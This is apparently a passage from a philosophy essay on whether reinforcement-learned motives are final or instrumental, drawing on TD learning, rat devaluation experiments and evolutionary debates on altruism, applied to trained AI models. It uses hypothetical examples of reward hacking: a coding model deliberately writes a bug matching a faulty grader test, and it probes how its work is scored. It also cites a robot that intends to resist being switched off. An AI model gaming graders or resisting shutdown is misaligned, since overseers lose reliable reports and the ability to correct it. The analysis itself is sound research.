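V(*s*) ← V(*s*) + α[*r* + γV(*s′*) − V(*s*)]

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. The learning rate α sets how far the value moves with each update, and γ sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward.

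Suppose an animal hears a tone and then gets food worth 1. Nothing of interest follows the food, so V(*s′*) is 0. If the learning rate is 0.5, the rule for the tone becomes

V ← V + 0.5(1 − V).

The value of the tone starts at 0 and rises to 0.5 after one pairing with food, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Suppose a light then starts to come on before the tone. No food arrives between the light and the tone, but the animal moves from a situation with no value to one with a value of 0.875. If γ is 1, the light's value therefore rises to about 0.44 after one pairing with the tone. Value can spread this way to things several steps away from any food.

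Something similar seems to happen in the brain. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes experiments in which monkeys pressed a lever when a light came on and received a drop of apple juice. Many of the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the juice at first, but with training they responded to the light instead. When the experimenters added an earlier signal showing which of two levers to press, the response moved to that signal. The prediction error behaves the same way, since juice the monkey fully expects produces no error. The experiments are good evidence for the learning mechanism, but they do not show that the monkeys wanted the light for its own sake.

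Now suppose the food becomes worthless, perhaps because the animal has become ill from eating it. The tone's stored value is still 0.875, because nothing has happened to change it. It will fall only as the animal hears the tone and gets the worthless food again, to about 0.44 the first time and 0.22 the second. An agent that instead keeps a model of the world can work out the tone's value whenever it needs it. It knows that the tone leads to food and that the food is worth 0, so it gives the tone a value of 0 before hearing it again. (Psychologists use this difference to find out what controls an animal's behaviour, by making a food worthless and testing the animal before it can relearn.)

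Both agents heard the same tones and ate the same food, and both came to value the tone because it led to food. The historical definition therefore has to treat their motives alike. On the present-structure view, the second agent's interest in the tone is instrumental, but the first agent's interest does not currently depend on wanting the food.

### Is a stored value a final motive?

Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, and write that the only purpose of estimating values is to get more reward. That purpose explains why a designer would build an agent that estimates values, but the agent need not share it. A stored value is therefore not necessarily an instrumental motive whose reason the agent has forgotten.

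Forgetting a reason is also different. A woman might keep an old key because she is sure it opens something, although she can't remember what. She still keeps it as a means, and would throw it away if she learned that the lock was gone. The stored value of 0.875 includes no belief, however vague, that the tone leads to anything, so learning that the food is worthless does not change it.

It would also be hasty to call the stored value a final motive, because it is an estimate of the food to come and so would fade within a few trials. People can lose interest in things they want for their own sake too, but we would not expect someone who simply liked the tone to lose interest because the food that followed it had gone bad. The stored value may not be a motive at all. If it only strengthens one response to the tone, it supports a habit. The animal would give much better evidence of wanting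 the tone if it found new ways to make it play.

So a stored value by itself is probably neither a final nor an instrumental motive. It is independent of the food over a few minutes but follows it closely over a few days.

On one theory, though, a stored value could itself be a desire. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, proposes that to desire something is roughly for the brain's reward system to predict that it will be rewarding, and a stored value is a prediction of that sort. We would still need to ask whether the desire depends on wanting something else.

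*Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that no motive is terminal or instrumental "full stop". The paper starts from a problem about what people are trying to achieve. If they are pursuing the reward signal itself, then love and science are merely means to that signal. If they are pursuing the satisfaction of goals they have acquired, we need to explain how they learned those goals without already having something to aim at. De Font-Reaulx's solution is that every motive aims at "basic value", a hidden quantity that the mind tries to estimate and pursue. Reward signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance.

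This resembles Mill's claim that whatever we want for itself we want as part of happiness, and has a similar drawback. Even if a single quantity underlies all our motives, some disappear when we learn that they no longer lead to a particular result, and others persist. The agent with a model of the world stopped pursuing the tone as soon as the food lost its value. It seems reasonable to call that motive instrumental to food, whatever basic value turns out to be.

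Timothy Schroeder thinks learning can produce final motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of an infant who wants a full stomach and a dry bottom for their own sake. If the infant realises that its mother's presence helps with these, it will want her there as a means. But her presence also regularly comes before food and a dry nappy, and Schroeder holds that this will tend to make the infant want her presence for its own sake, whether or not the infant understands the connection.

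An infant could have a mixed motive, wanting its mother both for her own sake and as a means to food and comfort. We could test this by having someone else feed and change the infant and seeing whether it still wanted its mother. The infant acquired both parts of the motive because its mother's presence led to food and comfort, so the historical definition cannot separate them.

Schroeder's claim goes further than the example of the tone, where food provides the reward *r* and the tone acquires only a stored value V. For the infant to want its mother as lastingly as it wants food, her presence would have to become more like a reward in its own right, keeping its value even if she never fed the infant again. The simple learning rule does not do this, because it changes V but not *r*. Schroeder may be right about infants, but temporal-difference learning does not establish the claim. The difference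 between acquiring a stored value and becoming a reward also matters for claims that means become ends when developers train a model.

A stored value can still last a long time if nothing corrects it. A miser who has learned to value having money, and never spends any, moves each day from having money to having money. If γ is 1, the prediction error is zero, so the value never changes. (If γ is less than 1, the value slowly shrinks.) He would have to spend something to find out that spending no longer pleases him. This is only a toy model, but it shows how a motive might survive for decades without becoming a reward in its own right.

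### Can recent history save the definition?

A defender of the historical definition could say that it should be based on what has recently maintained a motive, instead of what first produced it. Philosophers of biology have made this change to theories of function, with good reason. *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz 1999) gives the example of feathers, which may have first spread because they kept animals warm and only later helped them to fly. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) explains that the appendix evolved because it housed bacteria that digested cellulose, but humans no longer need to digest cellulose. On "modern history" theories, a trait's function therefore depends on recent selection, which often maintains a trait that is already common.

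On the corresponding definition, a motive is instrumental to an end if it has persisted recently because it led to that end. This fits the sailor, whose longing for the sea has not earned him a living for years. But it does not distinguish the two agents in the tone example, who reacted differently when the food became worthless even though their recent and distant histories had been the same until then.

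The new definition also fails to count some obviously instrumental motives as instrumental. A man tests his smoke alarm every month only because he wants it to warn him if there is a fire. He has never had a fire, so testing has never led to a warning that could have reinforced the habit. He would stop if he moved into a house that could not burn. His motive for testing is instrumental because of what he believes and wants now.

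The new definition also counts some final motives as means. A father's love for his daughter may last partly because she smiles when he comes home. If so, the definition implies that he loves her as a means to being smiled at. That could be true of some fathers, but to tell, we would want to know whether he stopped caring about her when she was too ill to smile.

Schwartz raises a related problem in biology. A useful trait may persist because there has been no variation for selection to act on, or because selection favours some other effect of it. For example, researchers expected mice without the gene *Syk* to have immune defects. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because the gene also has a role in blood vessel development. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for that role, even though it also helps the immune system.

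Schwartz proposes that a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and it has recently been useful because of that effect. This may well be a good account of what organs are for. But applied to motives, it would make Kate's love of surgery a means to her salary if the salary once encouraged that love and still pays her rent, even though she might go on operating without pay.

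Moving from original to recent selection improves the historical definition because it brings the relevant history closer to the present. When the recent past and the present differ, as they do when the food becomes worthless, we can predict what the agent will do from the present. The defender has in effect conceded that current dependence is what matters.

### Two senses of "instrumental"

A more modest reply is that "instrumental" has two legitimate senses, one about a desire's origin and one about its current role. We might call the miser's desire for money instrumental in origin, because he first wanted money for what it buys, even if he no longer wants it as a means. Biologists make a similar distinction between a trait's ultimate and proximate causes.

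The historical sense is useful because similar changes might prevent motives that arose in the same way. A parent who wants to raise a generous child, for example, has good reason to care how people become misers. Mill needed something like both senses, since he thought that virtue counts as virtue because it promotes happiness, and also that people should love it for its own sake.

But anyone who gives this reply also concedes the point, because a sense that refers only to origins does not determine whether the miser would lose interest in money if it bought nothing.

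Allport mentions a writer, W. E. Leonard, who had an intense phobia and traced it to a fright that a locomotive had given him when he was very young. Leonard could explain why he had been afraid then but not why he was still afraid, and finding the cause did not cure him.

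## Which present facts make a motive final or instrumental?

The claim that a motive now depends on a further end could mean several things. Suppose a finished coding model wants to pass the tests as a means to reward. This might mean that it would stop trying to pass if it no longer wanted reward, that a process inside the model represents reward and keeps the motive going, or only that this description makes the best sense of everything the model does. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder instead hold that we want for its own sake whatever drives a certain kind of learning in us. These accounts agree about the commuter and her bus ride, but they give different answers in stranger cases, and a trained model may well be one.

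### Would the motive lapse?

On the counterfactual criterion, a motive is instrumental if it would disappear when we removed either the further end or the belief that the motive's object leads to that end, and changed nothing else. A disposition that survives this test may be a final motive, or it may only be a habit, like the man's reaching for his old light switch.

If Finlay's argument in *Motivation to the Means* is right, an instrumental motive cannot outlive its end, because it is just the desire for the end, directed by a belief about how to achieve it. Finlay considers someone who wants a soda and so puts coins in a vending machine. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard had argued that the desire for soda cannot by itself explain why he inserts the coins, and that practical reason must supply the connection. Finlay replies that wanting something includes being motivated to bring it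 about, and that thinking of something as a means is just thinking that it helps bring that about. As long as the man believes the machine works, his desire for soda also moves him to insert the coins. On this view, the old miser's love of money would be a new desire, not an instrumental one that had lost its end.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) formally define intention by imagining that the end is guaranteed, rather than taken away. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would not light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if something else were going to destroy the car, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

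In their definition, an agent has a policy π, which is its rule for choosing actions, and a utility U, which measures how good things are by its own lights. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to some set Y such that, for some other policy π̂ it could have followed,

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set would do. (The full definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intends the outcome, so that lucky results don't count.)

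Suppose the coding model values reward at 1 and the effort of writing a program at -0.5. Writing a program that passes the tests is then worth 0.5 to it, and handing in an empty file is worth 0. If the reward were guaranteed, the empty file would be worth 1, and the model would hand that in instead, so it intends to get the reward. It also intends to pass the tests, since an empty file that passed would bring the reward too. Suppose instead that the model values passing at 1 and does not care about reward. Guaranteeing the reward would leave the empty file worth 0, so the model would still write the program. The reward is then only a side effect, like the damage to Alice's car.

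Under this definition, an agent intends its means as well as its ends. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and, along the way, intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off. We can separate means from ends by drawing the agent's beliefs about causes as a diagram with arrows. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Passing is strictly instrumental to reward if every path from passing to utility goes through reward, and final if an arrow leads straight from passing to utility. But to draw the diagram, we must already assume what the agent's utility consists in, so we learn a good deal from the definition about what makes something a means but little about what makes it an end.

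Nobody knows the utility function of a real AI system, if it has one, so the paper also offers a behavioural version, in which we fix an outcome and watch whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent would respond optimally to every such change and would alter its policy only when it gained by doing so. One of the paper's examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right kept running to the right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not, by itself, its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was.

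The behavioural version needs care, because holding one thing fixed can change another. GPT-4 translated some instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. It seems more likely that the added words revealed what GPT-4 was translating, or made it more cautious, than that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, as a naive reading implies.

### Two supports and a backup

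Suppose the coding model wants reward and also wants to please the user, and either desire would be enough to make it try to write a program that passes. If we remove only one of these desires, the model still tries to pass. Testing them one at a time may therefore make the motive to pass look final, even though it is instrumental to both ends. The obvious remedy is to remove both desires together.

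Ward and colleagues' definition can handle this case because it uses sets of outcomes. Suppose reward and a pleased user are worth 1 each and effort subtracts 0.5, as before, so that writing the program is worth 1.5. If only the reward is guaranteed, an empty file is worth 1, and the model would still write the program. If both are guaranteed, the empty file is worth 2, and the model would submit that instead. The model therefore intends both outcomes, which seems right.

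The definition works less well for a mixed motive. Suppose the model assigns a value of 1 to passing and another 1 to the reward that passing brings. Guaranteeing the reward alone is again not enough, but guaranteeing the pass is, because the reward follows from it. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the pass, so the definition classifies the reward as an unintended side effect, even though the model values it just as highly and would have worked for the reward alone.

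The counterfactual criterion can give the wrong answer when a model has a backup motive. Suppose the model is working for reward, and its desire to please the user is idle but would take over if it stopped wanting reward. It is like a hospital whose lights run on mains electricity, with a generator that would start if the mains failed. The lights depend on the mains now, even though they would stay on without it. To apply the criterion correctly, we must first disable the backup motive, which requires knowing that it exists.

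On the causal criterion, a motive is instrumental to an end if a process that represents that end is sustaining the motive now. If having produced the motive in the past were enough, the criterion would be historical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person's instrumental desire grows stronger as they want the end more and as the means seems more useful. This suggests a way to tell a working motive from a backup. If the desire for reward is the working motive, a model that comes to want reward slightly less should try slightly less hard to pass, even if a backup would take over at full strength once the model lost interest in reward altogether.

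The causal criterion must be loosened to account for forgotten reasons. Early in a long job, a model might write itself a note not to delete a certain old file. Hours later, the reasoning behind the note is no longer in the model's input, so nothing in the model represents the original purpose. The model may still be keeping the file as a means to an end, even if it can describe that end only as "whatever this was for". If it kept the file after learning that the note was a mistake, it would more likely be following a rule blindly than valuing the file for its own sake.

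Representing reward is also not enough, since people can think about things without wanting them. To find out whether the representation sustains the motive, we would have to change the representation, or the beliefs connected with it, and see whether the motive changes too. So the causal criterion seems to define dependence better, though counterfactual tests are still the main way to detect it.

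### What makes best sense of the behaviour?

Some philosophers doubt that there has to be a separate inner process. On the interpretationist view, which the encyclopedia associates with Donald Davidson, a person has a desire if attributing it to her makes good sense of her behaviour as a whole. She wants something as a means if we can already interpret her as wanting some end and believing that this thing would make that end more likely.

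Suppose the coding model writes the leap-year error into its program when it thinks the grader uses the faulty test, writes the correct rule when it thinks the grader does not, and keeps looking for information about how its work will be scored. Wanting reward would explain all three behaviors. That may be a good reason to say that the model wants reward, even if the network has no distinct component for wanting it.

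But if only past behaviour counts, several motives will often explain it equally well. If we also count what the model would do in new situations, the view is nearly the same as the counterfactual criterion and has the same trouble with backups. Interpreters also assume that an agent's means fit its goals, which can lead them to see a goal where there is only a habit. The CoinRun agent that ignored the coin might have wanted to reach the end of the level, or just have been running to the right.

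### Desire as what drives learning

None of these accounts includes much about what makes a motive final, beyond its not depending on anything further, which is equally true of a habit. Arpaly and Schroeder say more. As Pober explains their theory, to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers reinforcement learning. In their example, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. If his brain responds with a signal that makes him more likely to step that way again, he wants the smile, or what it signifies. Perhaps he wants his partner's approval for its own sake, and the smile is an instance of it.

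The reward theory gives a good account of habits. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and sees no point in it. On this theory, he does not want the radios on unless a radio's coming on reinforces something in him.

If we treat the coding model and its training algorithm together as one learner, a passed test sets off its learning during training. On this theory, the learner therefore wants to pass tests, and the reward is only the signal, much as Juan wants approval and not a burst of dopamine. So even on a generous reading, the theory doesn't support the idea that training makes a model want reward for its own sake.

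The model's weights normally stop changing after release. According to the encyclopedia's version of the theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, and a model with fixed weights does not seem to do this. The theory therefore appears to imply that the model has no final desires, and no instrumental ones either, since instrumental desires come from final ones.

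Schroeder faced a similar problem, because people still have desires when they are asleep. He answers that to desire something is to be organised so that representing it would help to produce a reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb that is still wired to its switch when the light is off. This works for sleepers. But when developers release a model without its training algorithm, they in effect remove the wiring, since passing a test would no longer produce a reward signal. Someone could reply that the company might resume training tomorrow, but it would be strange if whether the model wanted anything depended on the company's plans.

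A more promising answer separates the reward signal from the lasting changes it usually causes. A woman whose brain injury prevents her from learning anything new by reinforcement, but whose reward system still responds as before, presumably still wants her children to be safe. Language models can adapt within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. If a coding model's first approach fails the tests and its second passes, it may use the second for the rest of the session. Defenders of this answer could say that the model wants to pass if, inside the network, a pass acts as a signal that strengthens whatever the model has just been doing. Whether anything like this happens is an empirical question, since the model might instead infer from the results which approach is better.

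Defenders could also limit the theory to humans and other mammals. Pober describes the method behind it as finding which system in the brain plays the role of desire in the relevant species. Reward learning might be what desire is in mammals, while something else plays that role in software. This is reasonable, but the theory could then no longer serve as a criterion for AI models.

Pober's own revision identifies desires with predictions of reward. In his example, Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries one to be polite and loves it. The original theory implies that she had wanted frogs' legs all along, whereas Pober's implies that she forms the desire after tasting them. His revision still faces the difficulty about released models. Although their fixed weights can store predictions, he defines the relevant state by its readiness to trigger a learning signal.

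Learning-based theories imply that a creature that could neither act nor feel would still have desires if it learned in the right way, which critics find hard to believe. The released model is the opposite case, because it may act flexibly to get results yet learn nothing lasting from them. If it creates the "settings" file only to get a working build, then the build functions as an end, whether or not training continues. Learning-based theories may be right about how animals come to have ends, but they are probably not the best guide to whether a finished model has any.

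### Devaluing a rat's food

Psychologists have tested present dependence in animals for more than forty years. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others the free food. When the lever was returned, the rats that had learned to refuse the food they had worked for pressed it less than the others.

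All the rats had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Pressing the lever produced no food during the test, so the rats could not learn then that it led to food they now disliked. They must have combined what they already knew, that pressing led to that food, with their new dislike of it. The experimenters applied the counterfactual criterion by removing the desire for the end while leaving the rats' beliefs about the lever unchanged, and they found that the motive weakened.

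In a later study, published in 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. Devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The standard explanation is that with more training, pressing had become a habit that the sight of the lever alone could trigger.

The schedule of rewards matters too. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, only the first press after some time has passed produces food. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on the two schedules so that a press was equally likely to produce food in both groups. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. They got the same result when they instead matched how often food arrived.

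Perez and Dickinson explain this by what a rat can learn from pressing faster. If B is the rate of pressing and Y the rate at which food arrives, then on a ratio schedule Y = *n*B, where *n* is the chance that a press produces food. If that chance is 1 in 10, doubling the rate from 20 presses a minute to 40 raises Y from 2 pellets a minute to 4. A common formula for interval schedules is Y = B/(*t*B + *a*), where *t* is the interval and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. If *t* and *a* are both 1, the same increase in pressing raises Y only from about 0.95 pellets a minute to 0.98. So a rat on an interval schedule has little chance to notice that pressing more brings more food.

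This may also explain Adams's result. Dickinson suggested that habits depend less on the amount of training than on whether the animal still experiences a connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A heavily trained rat that presses at a steady, high rate no longer finds out what happens when it presses less. Two other findings fit this suggestion. Rats that learned to choose between two levers, each on an interval schedule, stayed sensitive to devaluation, while rats with the same schedule and only one lever did not. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that ten rats that earned sugar solution with every fifth press still adjusted to devaluation after 5, 22 and 43 sessions.

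The historical definition has to classify all these rats the same way, as it did the two agents that heard the tone, although pressing depended on wanting the food in only some of them. If we knew only that pressing had brought food, we could not tell which rats those were, but knowing the schedule and the number of levers would help a good deal. This supports the claim that history can be evidence about present structure, and suggests that the useful evidence may lie in details that a phrase like "it was rewarded" leaves out.

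### Overtraining people

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits in the same way. Volunteers pressed keys for snacks, then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day cut back. The study had only 31 volunteers.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, made five attempts to produce such an effect, including two close copies of the original experiment. In each, they trained people on a simple response, made one outcome worthless and tested them without feedback.

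| Task | People | Less and more training | Did more training weaken the effect of devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Slight evidence that it did not |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Unclear, but no difference between 4 and 96 |
| Pressing keys for coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Moderate evidence that it did not |
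| Pressing keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Moderate evidence that it did not |
| Pressing keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Moderate evidence that it did not |

"Moderate" here means that the results were about four times as likely if extra training made no difference as if it did. Devaluation itself worked well. For example, after the experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, people cut their responses to the cue for that wrist by 74% and to the other cue by only 2%.

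These results do not show that people are immune to overtraining. In one diary study, habits took an average of 66 days to form, so three days may be far too short. People may also form habits but override them when they stop to think. The volunteers in the 2009 study lay in a brain scanner, where noise and stress may have made overriding harder. But de Wit and colleagues are surely right that nobody then had a reliable way to turn healthy people's goal-directed actions into habits in the laboratory.

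Later work has had mixed results. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also failed to detect habits, using a different test in which responding starts to prevent the reward instead of producing it. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports a success with a phone game, in which longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players were more likely than others to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and collected more rewards. Using reward counts to guess which players had formed habits would therefore have tended to pick out the wrong ones.

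The test itself also has a problem. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they have not fully devalued the outcome. Someone who has just eaten a large bowl of crisps may still want more, in which case pressing a key to get them is sensible. Similarly, a coding model that keeps trying to pass after someone tells it that nobody is scoring may not believe them.

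## When does knowing what was selected support an inference about what is wanted?

Selection history may be most of the evidence we have about a motive when we can't test it directly. We cannot spoil a food for our ancestors and see whether they stop looking for it, and a company may want to know what motivates a model before anyone has run good tests on it. But selection depends on what a disposition does, and different motives can lead to the same behaviour. A rat that presses a lever out of habit gets the same pellet as a rat that presses because it wants the pellet. Selection can therefore favour one inner structure over another only if the two led to different behaviour at some point, or if one took more resources to build or run.

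### Updating on a record of success

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should shift our confidence between two hypotheses. Let F be the hypothesis that the coding model wants the tests passed for their own sake, I the hypothesis that it wants them passed only as a means to reward, and E some fact about its training. In odds form, the rule is

P(F | E) / P(I | E) = [P(F) / P(I)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | I)].

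The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which are our odds before we learn E. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable E was under each hypothesis.

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, our prior odds are 3:1 in favour of F, a probability of 75%. We then learn that the model passed a sound set of tests. If this had a probability of 0.95 under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3:1. Ten thousand more successes of the same kind would not change the odds either.

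Now suppose that one training problem came with a note saying that the grader would ignore the tests this time and reward the shortest program. The model wrote a very short program that failed the tests, and it got the reward. A model that wanted reward would probably do this, say with probability 0.9. A model that wanted the tests passed probably would not, but it might misunderstand the note, so let its probability be 0.2. The odds become

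3 × 0.2 : 1 × 0.9 = 0.6 : 0.9 = 3 : 4.5,

and the probability of F falls to 3/7.5, or 40%.

The same arithmetic applies to selection itself. In a hypothetical group of 400 models, 300 want the tests to pass for its own sake and 100 want reward. If we keep only the models that earn the reward on the sound problem, about 285 of the first kind and 95 of the second remain, the same proportion as before. If we instead keep only those that earn it on the odd problem, 60 of the first kind and 90 of the second remain. Real training adjusts one network instead of choosing among hundreds, but the example shows how a history of selection can be evidence of what a model wants.

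A second odd problem with the same result would reduce the 40% to about 13%, but only if the two results were independent given the motive. They may not be, because a model that misunderstood the first note might well misunderstand the second. The calculation also leaves out other motives, such as wanting to do whatever the developers seemed to be asking for. A model with that motive would have written the short program too, so this problem does little to distinguish reward-seeking from obedience.

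### Did evolution make parents care for their children's sake?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone wants another person's good for its own sake. Psychological egoists say that the only thing people want for its own sake is their own good. Hedonists, a stricter kind of egoist, say it is only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Both accept that parents want their children to do well, but they think parents want it only as a means. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection is more likely to have made parents want their children's welfare for its own sake, perhaps alongside a self-interested desire.

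Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, explains why parents are a good case. Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's reproductive success and raises another's, and they disagree about whether such behaviour can evolve. Looking after your child usually spreads your genes, so Sober and Wilson did not have to settle that dispute.

Sober and Wilson compare three designs for a parent. An altruistic parent wants her child to do well for its own sake. A hedonistic parent cares only about pleasure and pain, but evolution has made her feel good when her child does well and bad when the child does badly. A third parent has both kinds of motive. To judge which design selection favoured, Sober and Wilson ask which were available in the ancestral population, which produced care most reliably, and which used the least energy. They see no reason to think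 the altruistic design was less available or used more energy, so their argument rests on reliability.

Two of their arguments are that a hedonistic parent's belief that her child is ill will sometimes fail to distress her, and that her feelings must have the right strength, because her child's recovery has to please her more than chocolate ice cream does. Stich replies that natural selection has produced similar links between belief and feeling elsewhere. Believing we are in danger makes us afraid, and much more afraid of a tiger on the path than of stubbing a toe as we run away. Selection could instead have given us a final desire to protect ourselves whenever we believed we were in danger, with no need for fear. If selection could make fear reliable enough and strong enough to protect us, it could probably have done the same for the feelings that lead parents to care for their children.

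A third argument is that two motives are more reliable than one. If each motive produced help 90% of the time it was needed, and their failures were independent, at least one would work 99% of the time. But Stich points out that backups have drawbacks and that selection often doesn't produce them. People have no backup for a damaged heart or liver, for example.

The fourth argument is better, and Stich thinks so too. A hedonistic parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better. Suppose she gets up every night for months to a crying baby and feels steadily worse. She may conclude that helping does not make her feel better, and stop. As Stich notes, she could instead conclude only that she has been helping in the wrong way. Still, unlike the altruistic parent's care, hers depends on a belief about her own feelings that experience or a bad theory could overturn.

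Stich answers that evolution may have fixed the hedonistic parent's belief that "I will feel bad unless I help my child." People seem to have belief-like states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that ordinary evidence hardly affects. For example, someone who adopts a mistaken theory of English grammar still speaks English as well as before, because her beliefs about the rules do not change the rules that produce her speech. If the hedonistic parent's belief is a state of this kind, she is as reliable as the altruistic parent, and selection for reliability would not favour either.

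He concludes that Sober and Wilson's analysis provides no evidence for altruism. That seems a little too strong, because he has described one kind of hedonist that does as well as the altruist, and other kinds may do worse. Suppose altruism and hedonism are equally likely at first, and the version of hedonism with the fixed belief accounts for half of hedonism's probability. Suppose too that dependable care had a 0.9 chance of evolving under altruism or fixed-belief hedonism, but only 0.5 under ordinary hedonism. Its chance under hedonism as a whole is then 0.7, and learning that it did evolve raises the probability of altruism from 50% to about 56%. This shift is small, and there would be none if the only hedonists evolution could have built were those with the fixed belief.

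The fixed belief also makes the hedonistic parent harder to tell from an altruist today. Suppose a parent takes a pill that she knows prevents guilt and distress. An ordinary hedonist would lose her reason to help, but a hedonist with the fixed belief would keep helping, as an altruist would, because knowing what the pill does would not change that belief. Stich protects hedonism from the evolutionary argument by giving up one of the main differences we would expect between a hedonist's behavior and an altruist's.

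### Motives that give the same instructions

Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, makes a more general objection. He imagines a parent who follows exactly the altruist's rule, acting whenever she believes it will best improve her children's welfare. But she has this rule only because it brings her "internal rewards", such as a warm feeling or freedom from guilt. Since she behaves just as the altruist does, selection was equally likely to produce her. If Sober and Wilson reply that she would behave differently in some way, then psychologists should be able to observe the difference. But Sober and Wilson had turned to evolution because they thought psychological experiments could not settle the matter.

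This last step is too quick, because differences too small for an experiment to detect can add up over many generations. If altruistic parents left 1% more descendants per generation than egoistic ones, a population that began with equal numbers of each would have about 145 altruists for every egoist after 500 generations (1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145). No psychologist would notice a 1% difference in how dependably volunteers help each other, and a difference in energy use might not show up in their behavior at all.

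Brunero also distinguishes wanting something as a means from having a desire that is itself a means. Alice wants her father to be healthy because his health will make her mother happy. Barry wants his father to be healthy, and wanting this happens to give Barry a warm feeling. Alice treats her father's health as a means, but Barry doesn't, and he need not have any belief about what his desire does for him. So the warm feeling gives us no reason to call Barry's motive instrumental.

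We can ask the same question about Brunero's imagined parent. If she acquired the altruist's rule because it felt good, but would keep following it after learning that the feeling would never return, her motive is final and the feeling is part of its history. If she would stop, she is an ordinary hedonist, and her care is fragile in the way Sober and Wilson describe. Apart from Stich's parent with the fixed belief, it is hard to think of an egoist who would act exactly as the altruist does no matter what she learned.

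### The cost of working out when to help

The philosopher Armin Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against Stich in 2011, and later developed an argument from cognitive efficiency, which concerns the criterion that Sober and Wilson had treated as a draw. Piccinini and Schulz extend it in *The Ways of Altruism* (2018). An animal that helped only out of self-interest would have to work out whether each act of help would benefit it, for example by estimating how likely the other animal was to return the favour and whether the group punished those who refused to help. It would often lack the information, and the reasoning would take effort even when the information was available. An animal that simply wants to help its young can give the same help without needing this information or reasoning.

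A motive that takes less mental effort can still be the worse one, since an animal that wants to help everyone in its group will also help freeloaders. Piccinini and Schulz therefore ask how much the value of helping varied in the past, and over what period.

| What produces the help | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic response, with no desire | The right response hardly varies | Social insects cooperating within their group |
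| An innate final desire to help | Need is easy to recognise and helping reliably pays, but the best way to help varies | Parents with needy young |
| A final desire to help, acquired through reward | Whether helping pays differs between generations but is stable within a lifetime | Vampire bats that must learn whom to help |
| An instrumental desire based on self-interest | Whether helping pays varies from case to case, and the animal can work it out | A favour to someone who is bound to return it |

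The terminology in this literature can mislead. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2022), which presents the same theory, describes altruism of the third kind as producing desires to help "for the sake of the organism providing the help". This means that the learning process evolved because it benefited the learner, not that the bat helps in order to benefit itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* says there is a "taint" of egoism in such cases, but the taint concerns how the bat acquired its desire, and the desire may still be final.

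Piccinini and Schulz admit that their argument is not conclusive. One weakness is that a self-interested animal could decide once that helping a certain companion benefits it and keep the resulting desire, instead of reasoning afresh every time. But lasting desires may not stay instrumental, as the miser's love of money did not. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, suggests that instrumental desires will often become final unless the mind keeps careful track of the beliefs behind each desire and deletes the desire when those beliefs change. Keeping track would presumably take effort too. So an egoist who saves effort by storing conclusions about whom to help might end up with final desires to help people.

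### Giving people an easy way out

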